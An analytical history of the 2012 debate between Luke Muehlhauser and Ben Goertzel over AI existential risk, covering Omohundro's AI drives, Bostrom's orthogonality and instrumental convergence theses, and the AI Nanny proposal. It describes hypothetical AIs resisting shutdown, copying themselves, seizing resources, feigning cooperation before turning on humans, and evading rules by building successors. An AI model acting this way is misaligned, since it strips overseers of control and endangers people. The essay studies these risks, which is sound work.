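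There is a stronger case that the AGI researchers mattered as an audience and as conference hosts. Yudkowsky named competent AGI researchers as one of the two groups worth reaching, and in early 2011 two of the institute's researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, were preparing work for that year's AGI conference. The institute also drew part of its argument about instrumental goals from Omohundro's paper, which had appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, edited by Wang, Goertzel and Franklin.

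## The first Goertzel dialogue and the institute's admission, January to March 2012

Muehlhauser and Goertzel began a written exchange on 13 January 2012, about two months after Muehlhauser became executive director. He opened with six points on which he thought they agreed: (1) involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it; (2) people can enhance themselves by merging with machines; (3) humanity is on a risky course, because it has powerful technologies, often behaves stupidly and is unlikely to halt progress by choice; (4) AGI is likely this century; (5) AGI will transform the world completely, whether the takeoff is slow or hard, and could be either an existential catastrophe or the best thing that ever happens to humanity; and (6) getting a good result will take careful effort.

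Someone can accept all six points and still build an AGI without a proof of safety. Goertzel was doing so with OpenCog, and he estimated that its design was perhaps half implemented. Muehlhauser suspected the real disagreement was about how to reason. He had seen a tweet in which Goertzel quoted the novelist William S. Burroughs calling rational thought a failed experiment. Goertzel explained he had mostly found the quote funny.

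### Probability theory for limited minds

Muehlhauser used "technical rationality" to mean logic, probability theory and decision theory, together with what psychologists know about how people depart from them. Goertzel accepted probability as a tool, and OpenCog's reasoning engine used it, but he objected to making it the standard for all good reasoning. The mathematical case for that standard relies partly on a set of axioms named after Richard Cox. One of them requires, roughly, that a reasoner reach the same estimate of a conclusion by every route. For example, your estimate of the chance that it will rain and your train will be late should be the same whichever you consider first. Goertzel argued that only a mind with unlimited computing power could manage this for everything it believes. The size of the task supports his argument, since even 100 yes-or-no statements can be true or false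 in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a complete set of probabilities has to cover them all.

Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science has done better than faith because it comes closer. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very scarce, so the belief that it must resemble probability theory was an act of faith. He had a point, because a method that follows the ideal rules as closely as its computing power allows may give worse answers than a simple rule of thumb. Muehlhauser agreed that no machine would use the ideal methods exactly, because they are not computable, and said he was talking about what is provably best given infinite computation.

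They dropped the subject, but Goertzel soon raised the same doubt about the institute's idea of a machine with a goal. He also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real, which hurt his standing with LessWrong readers.

### The Mickey Mouse machine

The next part of the discussion was mostly about an example Goertzel raised, a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He pointed out that such a machine could be highly intelligent by his own definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and in his engineering he kept a system's goal separate from its methods of reaching it. Yet he felt that this goal was stupid, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why.

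Muehlhauser said he didn't know what it meant to call the goal stupid. He agreed that it was stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and he expected human intuitions to object to it. But he argued that for a machine whose utility function is highest when every molecule looks like Mickey Mouse, reshaping molecules is the intelligent thing to do. Goertzel thought Muehlhauser was just insisting on his own definition of intelligence. He guessed that within 100 years the smartest beings on Earth would have a better one, by which Muehlhauser's remark would seem like rubbish. Muehlhauser answered that he had only stipulated a meaning for "intelligence" and would happily do without the word.

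He then restated the question without it, asking whether a machine vastly better than humans at achieving complex goals, with a utility function that favors Mickey Mouse shapes, would decide to change that function. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely because the machine would judge any proposed change by its existing function and foresee that the change would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. He cited Omohundro's paper on AI drives in support.

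Goertzel replied seven weeks later, on 10 March, that he doubted such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes, so a real system might be driven partly by processes it does not deliberate about, in constant interaction with the outside world. Such a system could drift away from some goals and toward others, and he had a strong intuition that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He also took what he called a rough first stab at defining a stupid goal, as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted fairly flexibly with the universe and could change its top-level goals in the light of experience.

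This is much better than an appeal to the Cosmos, because researchers could in principle build systems of this kind and record how their goals change. It also exposes the assumption in Muehlhauser's question that everything the machine does follows from one utility function. But Goertzel's definition applies only if the builders let the system revise its top-level goals, and it rules out very little. The system is unlikely to end up with any single goal as specific as Mickey Mouse molecules, but people would be safe only if it tended to arrive at goals that leave room for them, and Goertzel gave no reason to expect that.

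One commenter on the dialogue discussed the institute supporters' usual example, a machine that maximizes paperclips. The commenter supposed that if the machine could examine itself fully, it would eventually ask what its utility function was for and find no answer. Given empathy and good early experiences, it would then work out a moral philosophy compatible with ours. Another commenter replied that a true paperclip maximizer would avoid such questions because they lead to fewer paperclips. If the designers instead left the goal open, this commenter argued, nobody could show what goal the machine would settle on, and it might become obsessed with My Little Pony.

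A different reader found some support for Goertzel in human history. Anyone who watched chimpanzees and tried to guess what they would do with general intelligence might have predicted more efficient mating strategies and dominance contests. Humans instead took to painting, composing and living as hermits, as though abstract ideas had taken over the machinery. When someone objected that this had happened only once, the reader offered Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen again from s occurrences in n trials:

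chance of happening next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

With one occurrence in one trial, this gives two-thirds. The reader rightly called the calculation embarrassingly naive. A single case can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of having a primate's brain.

Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse machine was impossible. He added that Muehlhauser had none that it was possible, even though the institute paid people to write and philosophize full-time, while Goertzel had to take on narrow AI projects to pay the mortgage. The next day Muehlhauser dropped the subject and left readers to reach their own conclusions. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel later conceded that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, though he still thought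 it unlikely in practice.

### "Plain vanilla Singularitarianism"

Muehlhauser had also asked whether *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* still reflected Goertzel's views, and Goertzel said it did. After the post appeared, Anissimov had told Goertzel that he would write a systematic, rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, but by March 2012 neither he nor anyone else had done so. Goertzel recalled that he had written the post in response to commenters on his blog who claimed the institute had already proved that a human-level OpenCog would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had told him several times that a clear argument need not be mathematical, and Goertzel accepted that. He suspected that anyone who tried to write out the argument would find huge holes in it, or that the staff had avoided trying because they already sensed the holes.

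On 11 March, Muehlhauser and Goertzel exchanged four messages. Muehlhauser shared Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier, and wished they had. Instead, he wrote, everyone had to wait for Chalmers to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit and turn his talk into an article. Muehlhauser then offered "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", his chapter with Salamon, as the institute's latest statement of its basic ideas, and asked which of its claims Goertzel most confidently rejected.

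Goertzel rejected hardly any of the chapter's claims, but he found it somewhat unoriginal and unexciting. He called its position "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", meaning what most people who expected a singularity already believed. He thought it might still be useful, because many smart people did not accept even that much. But Muehlhauser and Salamon had not argued for the positions that set the institute apart, which were the Scary Idea, Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the feasibility of a provably Friendly AI. They had written that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value", which Goertzel considered almost obvious, but the institute's people had told him something far more extreme in conversation, emails and blog comments.

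Goertzel was right about the word "could", because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can both agree with that sentence. Muehlhauser conceded that the chapter covered only the basics. He had wanted to make clear first that the institute's case did not depend on Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change, that the institute was not overconfident about dates, and that many paths lead to an intelligence explosion. Goertzel doubted that anyone could argue for a singularity this century without some extrapolation like Kurzweil's, but he acknowledged that he had lately been writing unexciting introductory material himself.

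Goertzel also corrected Muehlhauser's summary of his complaint. He was mainly bothered that some of the institute's core positions seemed almost certainly wrong, and without a written argument he had nothing to engage with. When he asked for one, people told him he would find the arguments implicit in LessWrong if he studied it long and hard enough. Muehlhauser said this frustrated him too. A clear paper would have satisfied Muehlhauser, but Goertzel also expected the institute to change its mind if the paper turned out to be weak.

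### The AI Nanny

One of Goertzel's smaller objections was that the chapter dismissed his AI Nanny too quickly. Goertzel had described it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) as a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what kind of singularity they wanted, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

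Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or their machines will have given up the effort. Goertzel presented the AI Nanny as one plausible way for that to happen in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that the makers of a Nanny would probably need to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself. If so, the Nanny would be no shortcut, since Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI requires solving the same problem. Goertzel asked for their reasoning, because he saw no need to design the Nanny for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser answered that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves to achieve their final goals better, as Omohundro had argued.

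That reply is incomplete, because one of the Nanny's goals is to stay roughly as it is. But it must also prevent anyone from building technology that threatens its work, and greater intelligence would help with that. The outcome depends on how the designers weigh these goals, and Goertzel had conceded in 2011 that specifying such goals precisely was a tough problem with no perfect solution. He wanted the machine to stay open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He claimed only that a Nanny might be better than the alternatives.

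The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his answer about Mickey Mouse. Critics of the Nanny had asked him why it wouldn't drop its goals and make itself a dictator. Goertzel told them not to anthropomorphize, and wrote that if an AI's architecture inclines it toward certain goals, there is "no reason why it would automatically be inclined to modify these goals". Six months later he told Muehlhauser that highly intelligent systems might naturally drift from their goals. He could hold both views if machines drift away from stupid goals and keep sensible ones, but that would require a definition of a stupid goal, which he had said he could not yet formulate rigorously. If a Nanny can keep its goals for two centuries, a machine with the same architecture and a worse goal presumably can too.

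Muehlhauser did not pursue this. He said the Nanny deserved several papers of its own, and he promised to reword a sentence in the chapter that seemed not to count Goertzel among the people working on AI safety.

### Three options and the admission

After recounting his exchange with Salamon about random minds, Goertzel ended his main message of 11 March by calling on the institute to do one of three things publicly. It could repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that many people in its community held it as an intuition and admit that no rigorous argument for it existed yet. He would regard any of these as honest.

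Goertzel said he took the matter personally because people were telling him that his research, if it succeeded, would almost certainly destroy humanity. He said he would stop and do something else if someone gave him a rational argument that it most probably would. He did not say whether an argument for a one-in-five chance would be enough. Other people's intuitions did not make him want to stop, and if they conflicted with his own, he would probably follow his own.

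Muehlhauser chose to combine the second and third options. He planned to write up clear arguments for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he still believed after trying to formalize the case. Without waiting to do so, he stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

This admission conceded the first of Goertzel's complaints from 2010, that nobody had written the argument down. The promise went further, since it allowed that the institute's executive director might examine the case and end up believing something weaker. The institute's supporters could also no longer claim his agreement when they told Goertzel that the proof already existed somewhere on LessWrong.

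But Muehlhauser conceded less than Goertzel had asked for. Goertzel wanted the institute to call the Scary Idea an intuition and admit that no rigorous argument for it existed. Muehlhauser called it a view and said that no such argument had been published. His wording leaves room for a good argument that the staff had never written down, which fits his earlier opinion that the institute's ideas mostly just needed writing up. He did not say that the Scary Idea was false or even doubtful, or whether he accepted Goertzel's reply about random minds, though he sympathized with Goertzel's frustration if Goertzel was remembering those conversations correctly.

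Muehlhauser gave no deadline either. The day before, he and the philosopher Nick Beckstead had talked about how badly they both wanted to write such papers if they could find the time. One reader, who had stopped donating because the institute lacked credibility, asked what Muehlhauser did all day and whether he could put some of it off to get the papers written.

Goertzel had not argued rigorously for his own view. He too was relying on intuition when he expected a caring upbringing and a roughly human-like design to make an AGI safe enough. A reader wondered how he could find it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value and still not be alarmed. Perhaps he was nearly certain that his own design would turn out well, or thought that someone would build such a machine anyway and that his had the best chance of turning out well. His earlier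 writing mostly supports the second explanation. That belief would be a reason to hurry, but it isn't evidence that his machine would be safe.

Goertzel thanked Muehlhauser for a "genuinely rational response", and they agreed to discuss Omohundro's drives next. Goertzel thought future AIs would necessarily have those drives only if fairly distinct machines competed for resources, and he doubted this would happen.

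## Orthogonality and instrumental convergence offered as the answer, April and May 2012

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) contains the six short messages that ended their debate. On 11 April, a month after Goertzel objected to Omohundro's account of AI drives, Muehlhauser replied. He agreed that the future probably wouldn't consist of fairly distinct AGIs competing for resources, but said he had never thought the argument required that. He preferred the version in a newer paper by Bostrom, and asked which parts of it failed to persuade Goertzel. From then on they argued mainly about Bostrom's two theses, one of which develops the idea behind Omohundro's drives but makes a more cautious claim.

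### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems set out to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and called them drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In March 2008 Omohundro had ten minutes to explain the argument at the first AGI conference, in Memphis. He later published a revised transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His main example was a chess-playing robot. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

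Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it with neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Once a chess-playing robot is powerful enough to change its own software, improving itself is one of the best things it can do, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. A careless change could also alter its goal, so it has reason to study itself closely first and to protect the goal. If its goals include playing checkers as well as chess, it needs a consistent way to weigh one against the other. Omohundro based this on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent must act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or it may lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis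 could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards.

The remaining drives need less theory to explain. A chess robot can't play while it is off, so by its own standards it should stop people from switching it off. It also has reason to get more space, time, matter and energy, since these help with almost any goal, and its chess goal gives it no reason to care who suffers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later put the case for self-protection in one conditional sentence about chess and the off switch. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, yet members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

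The sentence is hard to dispute as written. A robot that cares only about future chess, and understands what the switch does, has a reason to guard it. But a robot whose designers gave it a stronger goal of obeying its operators might let them turn it off, and Omohundro's phrase about counteracting the drives allows for this. Goertzel also intended to design carefully, so he could have accepted much of the argument without expecting OpenCog to behave like the chess robot.

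### Whether the drives depend on competition

Goertzel thought Omohundro had based his argument on evolution, in which AIs that protect themselves and gather more resources outlast the others. According to Muehlhauser and Goertzel, Goertzel suggested that AGI might instead take the form of a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds, in which both the individual minds and the whole network are self-aware.

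Omohundro used competition to explain why agents become more rational. In markets and in nature, he said, rivals find and exploit an agent's irrational habits, which pushes the agent to drop them. He added that a self-improving AI would go further, because it could look for all its weaknesses, including those no rival had found yet. But his case for self-protection doesn't mention rivals. Even a chess robot alone on a planet could play no more games once it broke down, so Muehlhauser was right that the basic argument works without competition.

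Competition still affects how confidently anyone can predict the drives. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain but argued that the strong claim needs extra assumptions. One is that an AI gains more from becoming hard to exploit than it risks by turning itself into a strict utility maximizer. Such a maximizer would sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain, so an AI that began without a utility function might fear losing something it valued by becoming one. It might also tolerate small losses, like people who fall for extended warranties but don't let salespeople ruin them. The assumption is most plausible where rivals are ready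 to exploit every weakness, as in the setting Goertzel had described.

They also tested the strong claim on humans, who have goals and some intelligence but often make no effort to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. One reader replied that giving up something useful for something you want for its own sake is no evidence against its usefulness, just as people who spend their money on trips to Tahiti still have good reason to earn it. The reader was right about usefulness, but people can have a good reason to improve their minds and not act on it.

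Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested that Omohundro's AI might serve as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers could then explain how their own systems differ from it. By that standard, Goertzel needed to explain how OpenCog differed from the model, and his plan for a caring upbringing was only the start of an explanation.

### A refereed paper from Oxford

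The paper that Muehlhauser preferred was closer to the kind of writing Goertzel had asked for. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated two theses about intelligence and goals and argued briefly for each. The paper appeared in the May 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines*, one of the journals that Muehlhauser had said AGI researchers read. Bostrom wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though he thanked Muehlhauser, three anonymous referees, and others for comments.

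The Singularity Institute could therefore point to an argument that outsiders had checked, but many of the ideas came from its own circle. Bostrom cited two papers by Yudkowsky and manuscripts by Shulman and de Blanc, and he credited Omohundro with the idea behind the convergence thesis. Goertzel had noted in 2010 that Bostrom did not accept the Scary Idea, so nobody had much reason to expect his paper to defend it.

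Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a psychological urge. Few people have a drive to fill out tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom began by warning against imagining machines as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi endlessly.

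Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that nothing in principle stops an agent, however clever or dull, from having almost any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

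Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and the thesis follows almost directly from that definition. Such skill can serve any goal, much as the same route-finding software can guide an ambulance or a getaway car. Goertzel had already conceded this about the Mickey Mouse machine.

Someone might object that a very intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a machine could know everything about morality and remain unmoved. Bostrom didn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he gave three ways in which it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

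1. A machine's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motive that its moral beliefs supplied.
2. A machine might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. Someone might build a machine so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires, yet could pursue any given goal.

The philosopher John Danaher had examined these replies on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, eight days before Muehlhauser brought the paper up. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he pointed out that Bostrom defended the thesis against objections but gave no formal argument for it. He found the reply about an alien machine weak because it assumes what the thesis claims, that someone could give such a machine any goal. He also doubted that other desires could always outweigh a moral belief, because a moral belief that moves people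 at all seems to give them a decisive reason. And he thought that skill at means-ends reasoning had to include the ability to form accurate beliefs.

Danaher was right about the alien machine, but Bostrom's suggestion that intelligence might not bring motivating beliefs is stronger than Danaher allowed. To plan well among people, a machine needs accurate beliefs about what they call wrong and how they will react to it. It can have these without believing that anything is wrong in a sense that would give it a reason to stop.

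Bostrom also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those of a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be brilliant at planning, and so could be intelligent without being fully rational. Danaher called this a dubious game with definitions, because people who plan well may be unable to sustain such an attitude. Bostrom's definition is sensible for forecasting, though, because a machine that plans well can do great harm whether or not philosophers would call it rational. But the definition is no evidence of how often the machines people build will combine great planning ability with strange goals.

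Danaher's best question was whether some goals might be incompatible with very high intelligence, if others are incompatible with very low intelligence. Armstrong (2012) soon defended the orthogonality thesis at greater length in *General purpose intelligence*, a paper aimed mainly at philosophers.

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis implies most combinations of goal and intelligence are "logically possible", but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Goertzel could use this to argue that a superintelligence devoted to pi might be very hard to build, and the institute could argue the same about a friendly one.

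### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom described three ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior even if it could have nearly any goal. If its designers are competent, you can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. If you know almost nothing about its goals, you can still consider what would help achieve most goals. The first method fits Goertzel's plan, which relied on competent designers.

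Bostrom developed the question about what helps with most goals into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental values, he wrote, are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and this holds for a wide range of final goals and of situations. From this he concluded that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five of them, most of which he and Salamon had already named in their outline:

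- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists in the future can work toward its goal then. A program that can copy itself may not care which copy survives.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions, though extra intelligence may not be worth its cost. A young sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and digests part of its own brain.
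- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what an agent wants from the same inputs, unless developing it and learning to use it cost too much.
- Resource acquisition: an agent with advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose.

Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro about rationality. He agreed that a clever bookmaker could take money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs, but noted that an agent that never expects to meet one, or never bets, loses little by leaving the inconsistencies alone.

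He made the bolder claim that even a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit, because it could always use more to check that it had really made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but still worth making if the machine had nothing more useful to do. He also claimed that a machine that could build self-copying spacecraft might harvest a large part of the universe by launching just one.

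On Bostrom's account in this part of the paper, competitors make the pursuit of resources less certain, whereas Goertzel had said that the drives need competitors. Bostrom's main case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which he called a singleton. It can gain a great deal by collecting resources because no rival can stop it. A mindplex whose members acted together might be in the same position. Bostrom wrote that agents with rivals of similar power may often find expansion not worthwhile, and that nobody fully understands the strategic complications. Muehlhauser could have used this passage in his reply but didn't.

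Bostrom drew modest conclusions. He wrote that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or humility, or that one with the final goal of calculating pi will avoid interfering with human interests. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to gain more digits by destroying them. Bostrom and Salamon had raised this danger in their outline. But Bostrom gave no probability that anyone would build such a machine. Danaher noted in Philosophical Disquisitions that the danger also depends on a third thesis, which Bostrom left implicit. This thesis also describes a possibility, that even superintelligences with seemingly benign final goals can do unfriendly things because some convergent goals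 are unfriendly to humans.

### Goertzel's Interdependency thesis

Goertzel answered Muehlhauser on 12 April. He allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He really doubted that, in practice, every level of intelligence was likely to occur with every final goal. He proposed instead an Interdependency thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent." He meant that in the actual world, the probability of each final goal depends strongly on how intelligent the agent is. He thought Bostrom had treated intelligence as if it existed in a mathematical vacuum.

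Goertzel particularly disliked Bostrom's remark that a superintelligence whose only final goal is calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. He complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He argued that calculating pi might be a very unlikely goal for a superintelligence, because it is fairly simple and doesn't require one. If someone did build such a machine and connect it to the real world, he expected that it would lose its original goal and end up with a less idiotic one.

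One reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel thought pi was a terrible example, because people with no built-in interest in pi already spend their lives finding patterns in its digits, inventing faster ways to compute them and building supercomputers to do it. The reader wrongly took Goertzel to mean that a superintelligence would get bored, but these cases are still an answer to Goertzel's suggestion that pi offers too little for a great intelligence to work on.

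A hostile commenter made a more technical argument, that a goal about the real number of paperclips is very hard to define because a machine gets information about the world only through its sensors. The machine might meet a badly defined goal by putting one paperclip into a box of mirrors. Omohundro had raised a similar problem in Memphis, with a chess robot that stops playing and instead increases the number in the register where it counts its wins. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. The commenter thought that defining such a goal was the hard part, and that extremely powerful software could design better microchips without one. If the commenter was right, even simple-sounding goals are harder to install than Bostrom supposed, but goals that capture human welfare are no easier.

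Goertzel didn't explain how the world would change the pi machine's goal. Another reader suggested that its makers or a government might shut it down, and that projects with silly goals would fail to attract money. This is a sensible reason to expect few pi machines, but it depends on the judgment of the people who pay for AI, not on intelligence having any effect on goals. The same discussion included a less comforting version, in which funders prefer machines that pursue profits, stock prices or national security, and those machines fill the universe.

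The difference between possible and likely is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI could have any of 1,000 final goals and that 999 of them would lead to disaster. Let p(g) be the probability that the machine people actually build has the goal g. Then

P(disaster) = Σ p(g), summed over the 999 dangerous goals.

Suppose an AI could have any of 1,000 goals, and only one is safe. If its goal is picked at random, with equal chances for all, the probability of disaster is 99.9%. If a design process has a 90% chance of producing the safe goal, the probability of disaster is 10%. Orthogonality is consistent with both results, because it requires only that all 1,000 goals be possible.

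Instrumental convergence is a reason why there might be 999 dangerous goals rather than, say, 500. Neither thesis determines p(g). To estimate it, you would need to know how people design and train their machines, how well they test them, and how often they catch mistakes in time.

The Interdependency thesis concerns p(g), so it and the orthogonality thesis can both be true. It is also less reassuring than Goertzel seemed to think, because intelligence and final goals would also be strongly correlated if more intelligent machines tended to have worse goals. Goertzel needed a correlation that favors people, and his only support for it was the intuition about stupid goals that he had already expressed in March.

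Bostrom's theses are a good answer to anyone who says that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be benevolent. If a capable machine can have a harmful goal, people can't rely on its intelligence to keep them safe. They can't rely on a harmless-sounding goal either, given what a powerful machine might do to achieve it. But Goertzel had not claimed that intelligence guarantees benevolence. One reader accused AI researchers like him of believing that a machine with the wrong goals would obviously behave ethically, and another pointed out that he "doesn't really say" so. In 2010 he had called a link between intelligence and empathy possible but not certain. He relied on design and upbringing for a good result, and neither thesis refutes his case for them or rules out that builders will notice a bad goal and correct it.

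One reader asked Muehlhauser and others to stop citing orthogonality to AI researchers, because the researchers either didn't deny it or could simply switch to talking about what happens in practice. This reader preferred to point out that nobody, Goertzel included, knows which goals are compatible with great optimizing power. Anyone who expects such power to lead toward human values should therefore have to argue for it. This is a better reply to Goertzel than orthogonality, but our ignorance about goals doesn't show that disaster is highly likely either. The thesis's name may have added to the confusion. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people readily take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which is a much stronger claim.

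### From useful goals to likely behavior

Goertzel accepted that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals, but he didn't accept Bostrom's inference that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. To him, the inference seemed to assume that something like natural selection would produce the agents, when people might instead engineer them carefully.

Muehlhauser answered on 19 April that the inference follows from what makes a system intelligent. An intelligent system works out plans that will probably achieve its final goals, rather than simply following a fixed rule for each situation, so it will find the instrumental goals that help. Programmers might add rules that restrict some of these instrumental goals, but he argued that a superhuman AGI would see that it could achieve its final goals better without the rules and would try to invent a way around them. Omohundro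 had made a similar point in Memphis about rules against self-modification. A machine built to avoid editing its own code, he said, might build another machine to run the improved version.

This answers the point about natural selection, since a planner can recognize that resources are useful without having evolved. It is less convincing about engineering. A reader objected that designers could program AGIs not to pursue such goals. Muehlhauser replied that a machine's utility function would prevail over any rule outside it. The reader then suggested putting the restriction inside the utility function, and Muehlhauser answered that this amounted to solving the whole problem of Friendly AI. Designers would have to specify the restriction correctly, but Muehlhauser gave no argument that limiting a machine's pursuit of resources is as hard as giving it a full account of human values.

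Goertzel focused on Bostrom's wording in his reply of 20 April. He called the phrase "wide range," applied to goals and situations, somewhat weaselly, because a wide range could still leave out the goals that careful designers would choose. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept the inference but would have rejected the premise.

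Bostrom used both versions. Just before stating the thesis, he wrote that "almost any" intelligent agent would probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because they are useful for almost any final goal. His formal statement refers only to a wide range of goals and many agents. Goertzel was right that these are different claims, and the weaker one implies little about a particular machine such as OpenCog. Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel tested the wording on an example. A reader suggested that Muehlhauser could have named a specific goal, such as getting a lot of computing power, and Goertzel could have explained why an AGI might not pursue it.

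Muehlhauser had also tried again to avoid the word "intelligence", this time by using "optimization power", the term from his chapter with Salamon for an agent's ability to bring about what it wants. He thought that he and Goertzel both expected AGIs to have vastly more of it than humans within a century or two. He wrote that such an AGI would "almost certainly" be working toward something other than what humans want, because human wants are complex and fragile, and humans are still confused about what they are. If its final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, it would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

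This was the closest Muehlhauser came in the dialogue to arguing for the Scary Idea. The words "almost certainly" depend on the claim that human values are complex and fragile, which neither of Bostrom's theses contains. Goertzel had disputed that claim in 2010, and Muehlhauser gave no new evidence for it.

Goertzel objected to the idea of optimization itself rather than returning to that disagreement. He compared Muehlhauser to a dog that views a human as an "eating and mating power". Humans do eat and mate, but the dog would miss most of what they do. Goertzel wasn't confident that anyone could usefully describe a superhuman AGI as optimizing anything. He may have been right, but if human concepts are inadequate for describing such an AGI, they are also inadequate for predicting that a well-raised one will be kind.

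Even someone who finds each part of Muehlhauser's analysis likely has to combine the parts. As another illustration, suppose that disaster requires three things: the machine becomes powerful enough to overcome human resistance, its goals leave out something essential to people, and nobody corrects them in time. If the three are independent, the probability of disaster is the product of their probabilities. For a disaster that is 90% likely, with all three equally probable, each must have a probability of

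0.9^(1/3) ≈ 0.965,

or about 97%. If each is 80% likely, the product is only about 51%. Real probabilities would not be independent, since a more powerful machine is harder to correct, and there may be other routes to disaster. Both considerations raise the total. But an argument about a "wide range" of goals can't establish that any of these steps is 97% likely.

### Intuitions stronger than arguments

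On 1 May, Muehlhauser wrote that the dialogue had reached diminishing returns. He referred readers to Bostrom's paper on convergent goals and to Omohundro on why advanced systems come to behave as optimizers, and he let Goertzel have the last word.

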